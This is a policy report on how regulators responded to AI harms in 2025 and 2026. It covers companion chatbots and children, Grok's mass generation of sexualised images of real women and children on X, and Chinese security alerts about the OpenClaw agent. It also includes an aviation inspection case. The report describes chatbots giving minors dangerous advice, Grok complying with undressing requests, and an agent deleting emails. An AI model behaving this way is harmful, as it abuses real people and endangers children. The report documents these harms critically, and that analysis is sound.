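On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. The *Preliminary Report* (2025), published a month later by India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB), states that Air India had skipped the suggested inspections because the bulletin "was advisory and not mandatory". The aircraft had received all the work required by applicable airworthiness directives and all the work in manufacturers' alert service bulletins.

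### What investigators have found about the Air India crash

The flight recorder showed both fuel switches moving from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, about three seconds after the aircraft left the ground. The engines lost power. On the voice recording, one pilot asked why the other had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he hadn't. The AAIB did not identify which pilot asked the question or explain why the switches moved. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion", according to the Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Report of AAIB* (2025).

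The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that the missed inspection led to the crash. Air India had replaced the aircraft's throttle control module in 2019 and 2023, for reasons unrelated to the fuel switches. The Wire notes that the module includes those switches. If the airline had followed the bulletin promptly, its engineers would probably have tested switches that were no longer on the aircraft by 2025. Nobody had reported a fault in the switches since the 2023 replacement.

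On 29 July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism, as IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026) reported. If the final report confirms this, the test the FAA recommended would probably have found nothing wrong with these switches. However, the finding doesn't clear the whole assembly, since specialists in Seattle were still examining the complete thrust control module, according to *Air India Crash* (2026).

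Investigators have also considered the crew. CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026) described a court filing showing that they had transcribed the cockpit recording and conducted a "psychological autopsy". The filing did not identify the person examined, and such an examination doesn't establish that a pilot moved the switches deliberately.

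On 18 November 2026 the government told the Supreme Court that the investigation was in its final stages, but the final report was still not public (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages'*). The government asked for another two to three weeks, while the petitioners questioned the delays and demanded an independent inquiry (Mehta, *Air India AI 171 Crash*). Investigators had still not publicly explained why the switches moved.

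### From a voluntary check to a one-week deadline

NDTV reported that Air India began checking its switches on Saturday 12 July 2025, the day the preliminary report appeared. On Monday India's aviation regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), told airlines to complete the inspections in the FAA's bulletin by 21 July. By early Tuesday, Air India had checked most of the group's 737s and about half of its 787s, according to Bloomberg's *India Orders Fuel-Switch Check on Boeing Jets After Report* (2025).

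The DGCA's notice was oddly mildly worded. In the passage quoted by Asianet Newsable, the regulator "hereby advised" airlines to complete the inspections. But the regulator also called strict adherence to the deadline essential and required airlines to report their findings. The Ministry of Civil Aviation's *Inspection of Fuel Control Switch* (2025) describes the notice as an order. According to The Wire, the notice did not cover aircraft that Indian airlines operated under foreign registration.

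Later in July Air India announced that it had inspected its entire 787 and 737 fleets and found "no issues" with the locks (AP, *Air India says no issues in locking mechanism of fuel control switches*). On 7 August the Ministry of Civil Aviation told Parliament that airlines had inspected their aircraft and complied.

Air India had therefore left the check undone for more than six and a half years, then completed it within weeks of the preliminary report. It started two days before the DGCA's order, so the order cannot be the main reason. The crash and the report's attention to the bulletin are better explanations, although Air India may also have expected an order. Other airlines had begun too, and the DGCA mentioned inspections by several operators in India and abroad. Its order probably mattered more for ensuring that every airline finished the check and reported the result.

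The DGCA could act quickly because the FAA had already written the instructions. The FAA also relied on existing bulletins when it issued its March 1974 directive within days of the Paris crash. The DGCA acted two days after the preliminary report, but more than a month after the Air India accident.

### Why the FAA left the switch inspections voluntary

The FAA said it did not issue a directive in 2018 because it had found no unsafe condition that would justify one. It based this judgment on the "limited data currently available" and promised to keep monitoring the issue. The decision involved a legal threshold as well as a judgment about priorities, since the FAA can't use an airworthiness directive to make every sensible precaution compulsory. Air India's later clean results are consistent with the agency's assessment, but the airline reported them itself, and they show only the condition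 of its own fleet in July 2025.

There is also a practical argument for using directives sparingly, although the FAA's bulletin does not include it. If regulators issued an order for every possible fault, airlines would have to fit more compulsory work into limited maintenance time and might take longer to reach urgent jobs. Organisations repairing software flaws seem to have had the same problem in 2025.

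A sharp division between compulsory and optional work creates a different problem. A busy airline can skip a job because no directive requires it, even when the regulator has recommended doing it at the earliest opportunity. Air India's explanation to investigators suggests that it did this. The recommended test involved little more than trying to move a switch on a parked aircraft, so the effort required is unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

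A regulator that lacks enough evidence for a costly repair order might still be able to require a cheap inspection, as the DGCA did. The inspection would also produce better evidence about the hazard. After 2018 the FAA asked for reports of faulty locks, but an airline that never tested its switches would have no fault to report. A lack of reports could therefore mean either that the locks were working or that nobody had checked them.

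## Companion chatbots and minors: from advisory to enforceable code, 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner (eSafety), warned families about companion chatbots, which are apps that simulate a friend or romantic partner through human-like conversation. Parents and officials seldom see what a chatbot writes to a child. Binding codes covering these apps took effect just under 13 months after the warning. In the meantime, American officials sent letters and demanded information, bereaved families sued, and several companies restricted what children could do.

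### The advisory of February 2025

The eSafety Commissioner issued an advisory on AI chatbots on 18 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner issued online safety advisory on risks of AI chatbots*. eSafety's *New safety advisory warns unrestricted chatbots threaten child development* describes it as the first in a planned series, mainly for parents, carers, educators and policymakers.

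More than 100 companion apps were available by then, many of them free and with little to keep children out. In the advisory, eSafety cited reports of children using chatbots for hours a day, as well as the suicide of a 14-year-old American boy. It warned of several harms:

- dangerous advice on sex, drugs, self-harm, suicide and eating disorders
- dependency and withdrawal from other people
- confused ideas about respect and consent
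- greater vulnerability to sexual grooming
- bullying, if other children find out
- overspending on paid features

eSafety gave most of its practical advice to parents. It suggested that they ask children about their online conversations, set limits with parental controls, notice triggers such as loneliness and boredom, and reduce a child's use gradually. Some parents worried that raising the subject would make children curious, but eSafety thought they should talk about it anyway. It referred educators to separate guidance.

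eSafety's request to companies was much vaguer. It urged them to adopt Safety by Design, which means building protections into a product from the start, but set no deadline and named no feature to change. This gave companies little to act on, like the British drug warnings whose only request was that doctors be aware of a risk. eSafety did make a mild threat, noting that exposing children to pornography is illegal in Australia and promising to use its legal powers to hold the industry to its obligations.

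### Letters and demands for information

Over the next 21 months, officials in Australia and the United States used every kind of instrument from warnings to laws:

| Date | Step | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 February 2025 | eSafety's advisory | Advisory |
| 25 August 2025 | Letter from 44 US attorneys general | Advisory |
| September 2025 | FTC orders to seven companies | Demand for information |
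| 16 October 2025 | eSafety notices to four companies | Demand for information |
| 9 December 2025 | Letter from 42 US attorneys general | Advisory |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 243 takes effect | Binding |
| 9 March 2026 | Most of Australia's new codes take effect | Binding |
| 10 September 2026 | California's governor signs Adam's Law | Binding, mostly from July 2027 |
| 25 November 2026 | Australia's parliament passes the Digital Duty of Care Act | Binding |

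The attorneys general wrote their August letter after learning that Meta had approved AI assistants that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. According to the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), the letter went to Meta, Google, OpenAI and other large developers, and to companion companies including Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI. It urged the companies to add protections against sexualising children and warned that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it". Brazilian authorities had gone further ten days earlier, giving Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas, PPC Land reported.

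The December letter was more specific. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the officials asked for safety testing, clear warnings to users and procedures for recalling a chatbot, presumably like OpenAI's withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update that April. They wanted companies to commit to changes by 16 January 2026. They were also worried about adults, and four of the six people whose deaths they described were over 18.

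Neither letter had legal force, but in December the attorneys general explained how they might sue. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, reported that they cited existing state laws requiring companies to warn users of risks and avoid marketing defective products. The FTC had taken the same approach with Log4j. Naming a law had also prompted German website owners to act, but compliance could be harder for a chatbot company, which might have to retrain its model or turn away customers.

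In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested for harm to children, approved characters and made money from users' engagement. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. The companies had to answer but did not have to change their products. Even so, having to describe safety tests to a regulator gives a company a good reason to run them.

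eSafety asked similar questions in October. It sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking how they had met the Australian government's expectations on child safety between July and September. Gordon and Levitan (2025), in *eSafety Commissioner issues notices to 4 AI companies*, noted that a company that failed to respond could face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

### The Australian codes

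Most of Australia's Age-Restricted Material Codes took effect on 9 March 2026. Under them, a companion service must either prevent its chatbot from producing sexually explicit and other age-inappropriate material or check users' ages. It must also provide crisis and mental-health information, according to eSafety. A company that refuses a direction from eSafety to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

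The codes cover only some of the harms in the advisory. They deal with pornography, violence and material about self-harm, suicide and disordered eating. Dependency is harder to regulate by restricting content, because a chatbot can foster it without sending any message that is objectionable on its own.

Australia's parliament addressed children's dependence on chatbots in the Digital Duty of Care Act, which it passed on 25 November 2026. The lower house had amended the bill's definition of harm to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage children to depend on them instead of people, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*. Children may still use chatbots. Companies that breach the Act face fines of up to 5% of global revenue, as ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026)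 reported. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called the Act an attack on free speech and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The US ambassador objected that heavy fines for vaguely defined harms would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

### California's two laws

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It required companies to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for dealing with suicide and self-harm. If a company knew that a user was a minor, it also had to suggest a pause every three hours and make a reasonable effort to block sexual material. These extra duties didn't apply if the company didn't know the user's age, so companies had little reason to check users' ages.

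California closed this gap with Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's provisions on minors. A company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). From July 2027, a company that admits children must also assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, undergo independent audits and turn off the chatbot's long-term memory of conversations by default. When a child seems to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

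Companies avoid most of these duties if they identify and exclude children, which many may decide is cheaper than making their products safe for them. Excluding children could protect them if the age checks work, but a child who gets past the checks will reach a chatbot designed for adults.

The California laws may also apply to some general-purpose chatbots, because both define a companion chatbot by what it can do, including sustaining a relationship over several conversations, rather than by how the company markets it.

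Other American legislators followed in 2026. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws that exempt educational tools, according to K-12 Dive. New York's legislature approved limits on features that encourage emotional dependence in minors (Digital Watch, *New York passes child protection law targeting AI companion chatbots*). In April, a US Senate committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026).

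### What the companies were doing before the notices

The answers to eSafety's notices are the best evidence of how little the advisory had achieved by itself. They cover July to September 2025, about five to seven months after the advisory came out. By the end of that period, the August letter and the FTC orders had added to the pressure.

According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, none of the four companies had robust age checks. They relied on app-store ratings or users stating their own age. Nomi, which had seven employees, and Chub AI had nobody dedicated to user safety, while Character.AI had 37 people working on it and Chai had 6.5. On half of its models, Nomi did not check what users typed for self-harm or pornography. Chub AI did not check any of its chatbots' replies.

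eSafety also found that Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. Chai's position is less clear than that of the other two, because it also told eSafety that it switched such conversations to a different model, which provided "resources and de-escalation for self-harm".

eSafety has no similar data from before February 2025, so the companies may have improved from an even worse starting point. But the missing safeguards were basic ones, and several concerned the dangers that eSafety had described in the advisory.

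The number of confirmed user reports is a poor guide to which service was safest. Over the three months, Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography, 1,527 about child sexual exploitation and 642 about self-harm worldwide, while Nomi confirmed four in total. Character.AI has far more users, and a company with no dedicated safety staff may miss many problems.

### What the companies changed

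Several companies then restricted their services:

| Date | Company | Change | Pressure just before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls and better responses to users in distress | Lawsuit over a teenager's suicide |
| 1 October 2025 | Chub AI | Withdrawal from Australia | Unclear; eSafety's notice came 15 days later |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI | Announcement that open-ended chat for under-18s would end by 25 November | eSafety's notice, 13 days earlier |
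| Early 2026 | Character.AI | Age checks for Australian users | Australian codes due in March |
| 8 March 2026 | Chai | End of free chat in Australia | Codes took effect the next day |

Character.AI made the largest change. According to Fortune (2025), it limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, reduced the limit over the following weeks and then ended open-ended chat for them. Minors could still use its characters to create videos and stories. The company said it was responding to reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

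That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show which regulator mattered. In the ten weeks before the announcement, Texas had opened an investigation into Character.AI, the attorneys general had written to it, and the FTC and eSafety had demanded information from it. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that families had also filed a growing number of lawsuits over the previous year. The company may have preferred to credit regulators because presenting the ban as a response to the lawsuits could have looked like an admission of fault. The Australian advisory, by then more than eight months old, may have contributed, but any of the later pressures could explain the change without it.

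OpenAI's changes are just as hard to attribute. It was defending a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to a teenager's suicide, and had also received the August letter and an FTC order.

The changes made only in Australia are more informative. Chub AI withdrew only from Australia, and Chai described its ban on free chat as applying there. American lawsuits would give a company little reason to restrict only its Australian users, so Australian pressure is the most likely cause of both changes.

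The dates suggest that the companies were responding to Australia's binding rules rather than its advisory. Chai acted the day before the codes took effect. Chub AI had blocked explicit companions in Australia from July 2025, and Australians who searched for some of them saw a message that began, "By law, some content is restricted in your country." eSafety lists Chub AI's withdrawal among the changes since its October notices, but its own dates show that the company left 15 days before receiving one. eSafety may have contacted Chub AI informally before then, or the company may have decided that complying with Australian law was not worth the effort.

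Nomi did less. It added a hidden instruction for its chatbots to reject child sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, and promised further age checks. Users can get around a system-prompt instruction like this more easily than a separate filter.

### Whether the changes protect children

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies. eSafety expected them to answer truthfully but did not run technical tests or do its own research to verify their answers.

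It is unclear when Character.AI's ban on chat for under-18s took effect in Australia. eSafety's guide to the app gives the company's cut-off date of 25 November 2025, but eSafety says in its findings that Character.AI removed chat for these users in early 2026. The ban may have started late in Australia, or it may have had little effect until the company could identify children who had lied about their age.

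The other restrictions have weaknesses. Chai's subscription makes it harder for a child without a bank card to chat, but it isn't an age check. Chub AI's block depends on a user's apparent location, which a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise. The company knew this, because its message to Australians about restricted content ended by advising them to use a VPN.

eSafety did ask children directly. In 2026 it surveyed a representative sample of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17. Among those who had ever used an AI companion or a general assistant such as ChatGPT, 3% said it had suggested that they could do something that might hurt them, and 4% said it had shared a nude image or video. About 5% of all the children had accessed an AI app intended for adults. These figures can't show whether the new restrictions work, because a child who had a bad experience in 2024 would count the same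 as one who had it after the codes took effect.

eSafety also found that 4% of children had used a companion app in the previous four weeks. This figure would be more useful if eSafety asked the question again. A fall would suggest that fewer children were able to access the apps, although researchers would still have to rule out a drop in their popularity.

The survey also suggests that officials may have concentrated on too few products. Only 8% of children had used a companion app, but 79% had used either a companion or an assistant, and 22% of those had used one to talk about their feelings or problems. That is about 17% of all children, twice the share who had tried a companion. Companion apps could therefore exclude every child without affecting most of the conversations that worried eSafety. The FTC's inquiry covered some of the companies that make popular assistants, but eSafety sent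 its October notices only to companion companies.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Adult researchers could open accounts posing as 14-year-olds, record how many passed the age check, and send each chatbot the same messages about sex and self-harm. Repeating this every few months could show whether a safeguard survived the next model update. In November 2026 the eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, called for regulators to have stronger powers and technical skills to examine AI systems independently, arguing that companies' assurances cannot show whether their safeguards work (Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*).

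## Grok's sexualised images, January 2026: warnings, deadlines and blocks

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which in January 2026 also owned the social network X and had built Grok into it. From late December 2025, X users asked Grok to alter photos of real people, mostly women and girls and including some children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Grok posted the results as public replies, so officials could see them, whereas they seldom see what a companion chatbot writes.

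Over about two weeks, governments responded with criticism, deadlines, investigations and national blocks, and X restricted Grok twice. Grok is a hosted model, so its owner could change it for everyone at once.

### How many images Grok made

By May 2025, users had discovered that Grok would edit photos of women to show them in bikinis or lingerie. Demand rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about 14 times as many.

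The reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. From this they estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, randomly sampled 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. It classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From this it estimated that there were about 3 million sexualised images in total. Its estimate is higher partly because it covers two more days, includes men and children, and counts any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear.

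The centre's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images in the sample. With sampling error alone, the true figure could be between about 19,000 and 28,000, and mistakes in judging age from a picture add further uncertainty. Neither research team established how many of the people shown were real or had consented, so the number of victims is unknown.

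Warning the public would have done little good, because a woman who avoided Grok could still find a photo of herself on X that a stranger had asked Grok to alter. Officials therefore directed their demands at the company.

### The sequence of official acts

X first restricted Grok on 8 January, when it began letting only paying users create images through Grok's account. On 14 January it announced a wider restriction, under which nobody could ask the account for images of real people in revealing clothing. The table shows the time from each main official act to each restriction.

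| Date | Official act | Legal force | Days to paid-only limit | Days to wider limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early January | India sends X a notice with a 72-hour deadline | Formal demand | Up to 7 | Up to 13 |
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | Referral, with no order to X | 6 | 12 |
| 5 January | European Commission condemns the images | Public criticism | 3 | 9 |
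| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, asks X to explain by 9 January | Request with a deadline | 3 | 9 |
| 8 January | Commission orders X to keep its documents on Grok | Binding, but only for records | Same day | 6 |
| 9 January | Japan asks X for improvements | Request | After | 5 |
| 9 January | UK prime minister says a ban on X is possible | Threat | After | 5 |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok | Binding | After | 4 |
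| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok | Binding | After | 3 |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | Legal proceeding | After | 2 |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | Legal proceeding | After | Same day |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocks Grok | Binding | After | After |
| 26 January | Commission opens formal proceedings | Legal proceeding | After | After |

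Some accounts date the paid-only limit to 9 January, probably because of time zones. Ofcom's deadline was the same day, and X met it, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*.

The Commission's order of 8 January extended an existing order to preserve documents, and a spokesperson said that it didn't mean the Commission had opened a new investigation, as GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* reported. X had to keep its records until the end of 2026 but didn't have to change Grok. California went further after opening its investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop that usually precedes a lawsuit.

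Britain's regulator, Ofcom, gave X four days to respond, and X met the deadline. Japan's government sent X's local subsidiary a written inquiry on 9 January and suggested that it might issue non-binding guidance if nothing improved. A week later X had not replied. Japan's AI law sets no explicit penalties, while Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The difference in X's responses is what one would expect if the company paid more attention to regulators that could punish it, though it may have had other reasons to answer Ofcom first.

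### What each restriction covered

The paid-only limit applied to pictures that Grok's account posted in reply to users on X. Paying users could still make the same requests, and anyone could still alter a photo with X's "Edit image" feature or with Grok's separate app and website. Conger and colleagues nevertheless found that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, presumably because most people who had been making them for fun were unwilling to pay.

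The restriction of 14 January dealt with the content itself, but again did not cover Grok's app and website. Ofcom (2026) called the restriction "a welcome development" the next day and kept its investigation open.

The countries that had blocked Grok later restored access. The Philippines lifted its five-day block on 21 January after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia followed on 23 January, citing new safety measures, and Indonesia on 1 February. By 19 March, xAI had also limited image generation in Grok's app and on its website to paying subscribers.

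### What Grok would still do

In the week after the second restriction, Grok mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, according to Conger and colleagues. Reuters later found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

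The most systematic evidence comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between 19 February and 27 March, they used ten accounts to sample Grok's recent public replies at random times of day. They collected about 2 million conversations, of which 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05% of the conversations with retrievable images. The figure falls to 2.94% without the 57 cases in which users presented themselves as the person in the photo.

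The January figures of 41% and 65% aren't directly comparable with the later 3%, because they measure different things. The January counts included any sexualised picture, while Fontana and colleagues counted only cases where Grok had fulfilled an explicit request. They also couldn't see images that users or X had already deleted. The share of sexual images almost certainly fell a great deal, though nobody can say by how much. The researchers still found new cases throughout the weeks they studied, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%.

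Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, the example X had given when it announced the restriction. Far more users asked for clothing to be more revealing (60.4%) or for a sexualised outfit (54.1%), and many combined several requests. X seems to have blocked the best-known request more successfully than other requests to sexualise someone's image. A filter that judges each request separately may also miss a series of small edits that together undress someone.

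The nine most active users accounted for 20.3% of the remaining cases, and 170 repeat users for 56.2%. X could probably have removed much of the problem by suspending those accounts, without changing the model.

The study didn't cover Grok's app or website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated content still on Grok's platform. Those images could have been months old, so they are weaker evidence than a fresh test of what the model would still generate.

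### The case for threats and blocks

X imposed stricter limits as governments took stronger action. It introduced the paid-only limit after criticism, requests and an order about documents. It restricted content only after two countries had blocked Grok, the British prime minister had raised the possibility of a ban, and Ofcom had opened an investigation that could end in a large fine. The blocks also gave X a reason to bargain, and at least in the Philippines, the government restored access in return for a promised change.

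The difference between X and the Grok app also suggests that the company was responding to regulators' powers and not only to bad publicity. Both offered Grok's image tools and belonged to the same company, but in mid-January it restricted the tools on X and not on the Grok app or website. Ofcom had power over X but determined on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Commission's proceedings likewise concern Grok's use within X. If bad publicity about Grok had been enough, the company should have restricted the app and website too.

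This comparison is imperfect because the images on X were public and attracted most of the outrage. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok itself, but xAI still didn't extend the 14 January restriction to the app.

### The case for publicity and Apple

X introduced the paid-only limit before any country had blocked Grok, so the blocks can't have caused that first step unless X expected them. Publicity was already intense by then and might explain the limit, along with Ofcom's deadline and the criticism from Brussels.

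But X seems to have been unusually hard to embarrass. On 6 January its head of product announced that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Musk joked about the bikini pictures, and xAI answered journalists with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies". Gellhorn expected publicity to work best on a firm that needs its good name. Here bad publicity may have brought in users, at least for a while, so it is hard to believe that shame alone changed the company's mind.

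Pressure from Apple is a more convincing explanation. In January Apple privately found that both X and the Grok app broke its rules. MacTech's *Apple threatened to remove Grok from the App Store over sexualized deepfakes* (2026) quotes a letter in which Apple told senators that X had "substantially resolved its violations" in its next submission but that Grok had not. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* reported that only a second attempt passed. Losing access to every new iPhone customer would have hurt xAI far more than losing Grok users in one country.

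Pressure from Apple therefore best explains whatever changed in the Grok app that month. The changes were evidently limited, since the app still let people make sexual content in private on 22 January, according to Conger and colleagues. Apple may also have influenced the restrictions on X, but its published account doesn't show whether it contacted X before 8 or 14 January. Advertisers could have applied similar pressure, although no evidence of this is as direct as Apple's letter.

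Apple was itself under political pressure. Three Democratic senators had urged Apple and Google to remove both apps, writing that ignoring X's conduct would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads (Senator Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). The letter had no legal force, but it went to companies that could cut xAI off from its customers, much as the CPSC asks Amazon to delist a product when the agency can't reach the seller. If the letter influenced Apple, then the app-store pressure was partly an indirect government warning.

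### What the dates can settle

The dates show that Indonesia's block didn't prompt the paid-only limit, and that the Commission's formal proceedings didn't prompt the 14 January restriction. They are of limited help beyond that, because governments kept adding measures every day or two. Ofcom opened its investigation two days before the 14 January restriction, and Indonesia acted four days before it, but the shorter gap doesn't make Ofcom the more likely cause. The restriction may have taken long enough to build that X started work before either of them acted.

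There is no comparison country either, because both restrictions on Grok's account applied to users in every country. Apple's threat also stayed secret until April, so anyone explaining X's January behaviour from the public record before then would have missed one of the strongest pressures on the company, and others may still be unknown.

Most likely, the early criticism and deadlines helped to produce an easy concession, and the danger of losing customers or paying fines produced the more serious one. The evidence for the role of fines and blocks is decent but circumstantial. It is much clearer that criticism alone didn't end the abuse, since X responded to the first week of criticism by keeping the feature for paying users.

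### The legal proceedings by December 2026

The formal cases have moved far more slowly than X did. French police searched X's Paris offices in February, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in the city in April. In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law.

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the site (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It had not decided the case by 3 December. Large platforms must report on such risks every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, according to Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the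 same week that Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle questions whether new rules are the best answer when regulators haven't vigorously enforced the old ones.

On 23 November the attorneys general of Oregon and Virginia sued X, the former xAI and their current owner, Musk's SpaceX. Virginia alleges that the companies deliberately removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). Both states say that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and Oregon also argues that offering Grok with such weak protection was itself an unlawful trade practice (Popular AI, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*, 2026). No court has ruled on these claims. If Virginia is right about the motive, the companies already knew about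 the hazard that a warning would have described.

Ofcom's investigation is also unfinished. In February and March its researchers tested Grok on X, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) records that by 14 October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding against X. Ofcom had found a separate fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. X fixed the fault immediately when Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside that part of the case to concentrate on illegal content.

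## Cybersecurity alerts about AI agents and hacking models, 2026

Unlike Grok, the AI agent OpenClaw runs on whatever computer its user chooses, so when it spread quickly in China in early 2026, officials there had to persuade tens of thousands of users to change their own settings. From April, cybersecurity agencies in several other countries warned organisations about AI models that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws. The organisations could not stop attackers from using these models.

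### An agent with weak default settings

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw as open-source software in November 2025. It connects an AI model to the user's computer. The user can ask for a task in ordinary language, and the agent can read files, open a browser and run programs to carry it out. Chinese users nicknamed it the "lobster" after its logo.

The AI agent OpenClaw needs extensive access to a user's computer. According to China Daily, China's national cybersecurity emergency team, CNCERT, called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that an attacker who broke in could easily take control of the whole system. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) reports that the team also found several plug-ins to be malicious or potentially unsafe. Even without an attacker, OpenClaw could misunderstand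 an instruction and delete important emails.

Most people had no reason to make their copy of OpenClaw reachable from the internet, but many did. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 21,639 reachable copies on 31 January 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). Most of them required a secret token before accepting commands, so a stranger could find but not immediately use them. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reports that the United States had the most visible copies, followed by China and Singapore.

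### What Chinese officials asked for

The alert of 10 March was not the first. China's industry ministry had warned about OpenClaw on 5 February, a date that VOI's *China Warns of OpenClaw Security Threat* takes from Reuters. More notices followed within weeks:

| Date | Issuer | Content | Force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 February | Industry ministry | Check whether copies are exposed to the internet; add identity checks and access controls | Advice |
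| 10 March | CNCERT | Warning about weak default settings, unsafe plug-ins and accidental deletions | Advice |
| 11 March | Industry ministry's vulnerability database | "Six dos and six don'ts" | Advice |
| Reported 11 March | Chinese authorities, to state banks, companies and agencies | Do not install OpenClaw on office computers | Instruction to employers |
| 13 March | Public security ministry's information-security centre | Warning about the growing number of copies exposed to the internet | Advice |
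| 22 March | CNCERT and an industry association | Guidelines for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers | Advice |

In February the ministry said it had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings. StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw's Security Risks* noted that the warning was not an outright ban.

The "six dos and six don'ts" were more detailed. According to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026), the ministry's database recommended installing official updates, strictly limiting internet exposure, giving the agent only the access it needs, using add-on skill marketplaces with care, guarding against scams and browser hijacking, and building long-term defences. A company's security staff could work through that list, but an ordinary user might not know how to do more than install the updates. At the height of the craze, hundreds of people queued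 outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen so that engineers could install OpenClaw for them, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine*. People who needed that help probably couldn't check the program's network exposure afterwards.

The guidelines of 22 March were more practical for ordinary users. Xinhua's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, developers* (2026) reported that they advised these users to install OpenClaw on a separate device or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one. A mistake or break-in would then do less damage, even if the user got the settings wrong.

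### Bans at work and subsidies outside it

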